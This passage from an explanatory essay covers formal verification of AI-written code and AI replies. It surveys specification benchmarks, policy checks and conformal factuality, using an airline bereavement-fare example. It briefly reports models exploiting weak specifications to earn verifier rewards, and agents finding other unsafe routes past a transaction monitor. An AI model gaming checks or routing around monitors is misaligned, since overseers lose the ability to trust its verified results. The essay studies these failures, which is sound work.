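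Whole software projects are harder. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents the specifications for 43 software repositories and 90 minutes to write all the code and proofs for each. The best agent, which ran on GPT-5.5, satisfied 87.3% of the individual specifications but completed only 27 repositories. The specifications it missed tended to depend on facts about the whole repository, which it had to discover and prove first. In a few cases an agent replaced an efficient algorithm with a slower one that was easier to prove correct, so a verified program can be slower than an unverified one even when both give the right answers.

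The same agent did no better when the researchers supplied the code and asked only for the proofs, completing 25 repositories. Scores are higher on tests that ask for one proof at a time. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (Lwin, 2026) reports solving all 100 tasks in one such test with each of several models, in one case for $62 in total. Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*, had solved nearly all the problems in existing tests, so they generated harder ones from programming problems. Their system proved 52.7% of a sample of 2,000 new statements, with half an hour for each. The generator deliberately produces some false statements, so even a perfect prover might not reach 100%.

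For small programs, then, satisfying a specification is no longer very difficult. The insurance claims handler's payment formula fits on one line, and an agent could probably write a program for it and prove it correct at little cost. Formal verification could therefore cover some work that people could always have specified but that was too expensive to verify.

### What an accepted proof can leave out

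A verifier can accept an incorrect program if the specification is too weak. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, repeated an earlier vericoding experiment with Claude Opus 4.7. On a set of simple programming tasks, the verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition, the part of a specification that defines a correct output. The proofs could still establish, for example, that a program always finishes, but not that its answers are right. Vempaty and colleagues blame how people report such results, since the original experiment's prompt had no instruction to write a postcondition.

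In another example, the postcondition exists but is too weak. The program should return the largest number in a list, but the postcondition requires only that the output be at least zero. A program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 passes.

Models can learn to exploit such gaps. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained models to write Dafny programs and rewarded them when the verifier accepted the result. The reward rate rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but some of the increase came from models exploiting weak formal specifications instead of solving the problems, another example of Goodhart's law. After Tan removed the vulnerable tasks, a more elaborate training run raised the success rate from 9.7% to 31.1%.

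Weak specifications matter even without this kind of training. Bursuc and colleagues read a small sample of their successful results and judged about 9% of the specifications too weak. Another 15% were poor translations of specifications from other sources.

### Writing the specification

Writing a specification is slow for people too. Tan mentions a project in which expert mathematicians spent a month translating the statement of one theorem into Lean, not counting work on the proof.

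*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can write formal specifications for 581 problems from the programming contest website Codeforces. The model reads each problem in English and writes two formulas, one for which inputs are allowed and one for which outputs are correct. The researchers then run the formulas on examples with known correct verdicts, including inputs that contestants devised to break one another's programs. A specification passes only if it gives the right verdict on every example.

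Agarwal and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a simpler problem, which is to find the first position of a number k in a sorted list, or return −1 if k isn't there. For a list a₀, …, aₙ₋₁ and an output p, a correct output formula is

(p = −1 ∧ no aᵢ equals k) ∨ (0 ≤ p < n ∧ aₚ = k ∧ no aᵢ with i < p equals k)

where ∨ means "or". Leaving out the last condition lets a program return any position where k appears. A verifier would then approve a program that gives wrong answers. Leaving out the −1 case has the opposite effect, because correct programs fail the check. At least somebody is likely to notice that.

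The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote acceptable specifications for 77.8% of the problems, and the other leading models did so for 51.1% to 57.8%. They often failed on problems for which they could write a correct program. Grading the specifications with another language model would have missed 26% of the failures that the examples exposed.

Contest problems are also easier to specify formally than most tasks, because the problem setter has already decided exactly what counts as a correct answer and thousands of contestants have tested that decision. An airline that wants good condolence letters has no such definition to translate. The 77.8% therefore measures how well a model turns precise English into logic, which is only the last step in specifying most work.

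Examples can miss a useless specification as well. Nair, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Type-checking*, compared ways of grading specifications on 350 Lean tasks. A specification in this form requires of a program C that, for every input x,

if P(x), then Q(x, C(x))

where P describes the allowed inputs and Q the correct outputs. As a control, the researchers wrote a specification whose Q gave the right verdict on every test output but whose P accepted none of the inputs that the program was supposed to handle. If P is false for every input, every program satisfies the specification, just as an airline could truthfully promise to refund every claim it receives on 30 February. The control exposes a blind spot in grading by outputs alone. It isn't evidence of how often models make this mistake.

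### Judging is easier than writing the standard

People can usually recognise a good letter even if they can't define one, and models show a similar pattern. In one experiment in *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a model was given a list of 15 words and a rule such as "contains a double letter". It either judged the words one at a time or listed all those that fit. The researchers scored both tasks with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises wrong inclusions as well as omissions. Larger models scored higher than small ones on both tasks, rising from 0.60 to 0.77 for judging and from 0.26 to 0.48 for listing.

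The results for code are more relevant to specifications. Models achieved F1 scores of 0.74 to 0.90 when judging whether programs were correct. But when they wrote test suites to define correctness, the suites accepted only 19% to 42% of correct programs, largely because the models had invented requirements that weren't in the problem.

These models answered without reasoning first. When Chen and colleagues let GPT-5.1 reason, its gap on the word lists fell from 0.26 to 0.01. Models also scored about 0.99 when asked to write the rule as a program, though the prompt had already given them the rule. On test suites, reasoning cut Claude Opus's gap from 0.27 to 0.10 but didn't help GPT-5.1. So the weakness seems to persist most when there is no short rule to restate, as is the case when specifying a condolence letter.

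Models have done even worse at translating ordinary instructions into planning problems. A planning problem lists the starting situation, the available actions with the conditions for each, and the goal, and software searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reports that between 24.8% and 34.2% of models' translations on one benchmark had the right meaning. Suppose an airline's instructions let customers apply for a reduced fare only before they fly, and the translation drops that condition. The result is still a well-formed planning problem, and the software could correctly derive a plan in which the customer flies first and applies afterwards. The survey covers work from 2022 onwards, so current models may do much better.

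### Checking part of a reply

An airline could catch the error that cost Air Canada $650.88 by checking only what a reply tells customers about the airline's own rules. This check doesn't require a complete definition of a good reply, or the complete definition of harm that Young argues is impossible.

Let e mean that the customer can get the reduced fare, a the time of the application and d the time of departure. The policy is then

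e → a < d

where the arrow means "only if". The check has three steps:

1. Staff write the policy as formulas once, and review them.
2. For each reply, a language model turns the statements about fares into formulas. "You can claim the discount after your trip" becomes e ∧ a > d.
3. A solver searches for a situation in which the policy and the statement are both true. Here there is none, so the software blocks the reply.

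The solver can also search for a situation in which the policy is true and the statement is false. If it finds none, the statement follows from the policy. If both searches succeed, the policy does not determine whether the statement is true. Amazon Web Services sells a tool of this kind, called Automated Reasoning checks.

The second step has no proof of correctness. If the language model translates each statement correctly 98% of the time, and its errors are independent, a reply with ten statements has no translation errors about 82% of the time.

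To see how much of a conversation this covers, imagine a customer whose grandmother has died. The funeral is on Thursday afternoon, and she asks whether she can book now and claim the discount later. The table splits a good reply into its sentences:

| Sentence | Can software check it? |
|---|---|
| I'm so sorry about your grandmother. | No. Software can confirm that the customer mentioned her grandmother, but not that the sentence is kind. |
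| We do have a reduced fare for bereavement. | Yes, against the policy |
| You need to apply before you fly, because we can't refund the difference afterwards. | Yes, against the policy |
| There are still seats on the 9:10 flight on Wednesday. | Yes, against the booking system |
| That should leave you plenty of time before the funeral. | Partly. The arrival time is a fact, but "plenty" is a judgment. |
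| If you'd rather not fill in forms today, you can phone and we'll do it for you. | Partly. The policy can confirm that the service exists, but not that suggesting it is considerate. |
| Take care of yourself this week. | No |

Software can fully check three of the seven sentences. If the airline deleted the other four, the reply would pass every check but read as a bare list of facts. The checker would also pass a reply that left out something the customer needed to know, unless someone had required it.

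A policy check is therefore a safety specification, and it increases the share of work with a safety specification much more than the share with a task specification. The claims handler in the earlier example spends 14 hours a week explaining decisions, work that has neither kind of specification. Adding a policy check would raise the share of the job with at least a safety specification from 32% to 67%, weighted by cost, while the share with a task specification would stay at 12%.

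### A statistical guarantee for claims

Conformal factuality, which Christopher Mohri and Tatsunori Hashimoto proposed in 2024, doesn't need a policy written in logic. It deletes doubtful claims from a reply until there is a known chance that all the rest are true:

1. People split n past replies into separate claims and mark each claim true or false.
2. A program gives every claim a confidence score. For each reply, the researchers record the highest score that any false claim received, or zero if every claim was true.
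3. They sort these n numbers and choose the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Call it q.
4. In each new reply, the software deletes every claim that scores q or less.

The chance that all the remaining claims are true is then at least 1 − α. With 99 past replies and α = 0.1, q is the 90th smallest number. If the new reply is like the old ones, the score of its highest-scoring false claim is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 possible positions among their numbers. That score therefore has at least a 90% chance of being no more than q, in which case the software deletes every false claim. Related methods limit the average share of false claims.

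This guarantee holds only on average across all customers. If one conversation in twenty is about bereavement, every reply to a bereaved customer could contain an error while 95% of replies overall were correct. An airline could reduce this problem by calibrating separately on bereavement conversations, if it had enough of them. The method also can't assess a sentence like "I'm so sorry about your grandmother", which makes no factual claim that people could mark as false. A reply with every claim deleted always meets the guarantee.

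Checking an AI agent's actions, rather than its statements, involves a similar trade-off. Dantas and colleagues describe a study of agents that carry out transactions, in which a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. This is only one study, but it illustrates why blocking unsafe actions isn't enough to get tasks done.

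### ARIA's change of course

ARIA's programme originally planned to fund work on the first skill, with one strand paying a dedicated team to develop AI systems that could use the programme's formal tools. ARIA cancelled that strand in November 2025. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that each leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that many of the necessary abilities would soon arrive anyway, and that he would more likely than not have turned down every applicant.

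The £18 million set aside for that strand went to the programme's general toolkit for mathematical modelling and proof. As a first demonstration, Dalrymple favoured a formally verified firewall for connections over the open internet, such as those between parts of a power grid or an air traffic control system. A firewall is a sensible place to start because people can often state exactly which traffic it should let through and which it should block.

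In her May 2026 thesis, Ammann gives two reasons for starting with cybersecurity. AI is making attacks more dangerous, and it could also reduce the effort that proofs require, which has historically risen steeply with the size of the software. She cites a US military research programme in which verified components withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a helicopter with people aboard.

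The thesis also gives a good deal of attention to the second skill. As machines take over more of the proving, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, so Ammann wants tools that help people inspect these by finding edge cases and hidden assumptions. She also wants tools that help people articulate their goals when their knowledge is spread over several people or is tacit, which is Polanyi's problem. For example, an experienced claims handler might sense that a settlement is unfair without being able to explain why. Software could show the handler pairs of settlements, ask which is fairer, and propose a rule that fits the answers. This would use the skill of judging, which people and models both have, to help with the harder skill of writing a standard.

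These are research goals so far. The thesis lists dozens of possible applications, from compilers to vaccine supply chains and hospital triage, but none is similar to writing a condolence letter. Eliciting someone's goals may also show that those goals depend on the reader or change from case to case. Better tools would then help describe the problem more clearly but would not produce a specification.

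### Crediting a verified program that a black-box model wrote

Suppose an airline has a black-box model write the program that decides who qualifies for the bereavement fare. Staff write and check the specification, and a verifier confirms that the program meets it. The program then runs without a neural network. It isn't obvious whether a comparison should count this as a success for the analyzable approach or for the black-box model.

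Tegmark would presumably count it in favor of the analyzable approach. He wants people to stop deploying their most powerful neural networks and instead have them discover algorithms and write them out as verified software. He argues that if a scientist found a better way to fly a rocket to the space station, we would ask for the code and verify it, not put the scientist at the controls. He conjectures that the more intelligent a network is, the larger the share of its knowledge people can extract this way. He offers no measurements, and human experts give us reason to doubt it, since much of their skill has proved hard to write down.

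The ten-task example shows how much the choice matters. People built the analyzable systems for tasks 1 to 3 without help from AI. Suppose a black-box model now writes verified programs for tasks 4 to 6. People wrote and checked the specifications for tasks 4 and 5, but the model wrote the specification for task 6, and nobody has checked it. For task 7, the model produces a new delivery schedule every morning, and a verifier checks each schedule before anyone uses it. As before, the first three tasks account for 10% of the total value. Suppose each of the next four accounts for 5%.

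| What counts as analyzable | Tasks covered | Coverage by number | Coverage by value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only systems built without a black-box model | 1–3 | 30% | 10% |
| Also verified programs that run without one, if people checked the specification | 1–5 | 50% | 20% |
| Also verified programs whose specifications nobody checked | 1–6 | 60% | 25% |
| Also black-box outputs that pass a verifier | 1–7 | 70% | 30% |

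Which row to use depends on what a country has decided to give up. The first row applies if it bans black-box models. The second applies if it lets these models write software but not run anything, which is roughly Tegmark's proposal. The last row fits guaranteed safe AI, which can keep a black-box model at its core, although the strictest containment would also require each schedule to be the only correct answer. The third row is hard to defend for any purpose after Vempaty and colleagues' results, because the program for task 6 might have been proved to do almost nothing.

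The competitive loss changes less than the coverage does. Suppose a rival's models do all its work at a tenth of the cost of human labour, while the country uses models at the same cost for the work a rule covers and people for the rest. The country's costs are then 9.1 times the rival's under the first rule and 7.3 times under the last.

The black-box model's column should also include the verified programs, since anyone who uses that model can run them too. On tasks 4 and 5, both sides could use the same program, so the capability gap would be zero. Counting a program in both columns would be a problem only if someone added the columns together.

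A country that banned black-box models might still get the benefit of the second row by importing verified programs. Tegmark says a proof checker can be as short as 300 lines of Python, so the country wouldn't have to trust the model that wrote the program or the rival that owned the model. But the country would need a new program and proof whenever the rules changed, and it would have to read every specification itself.
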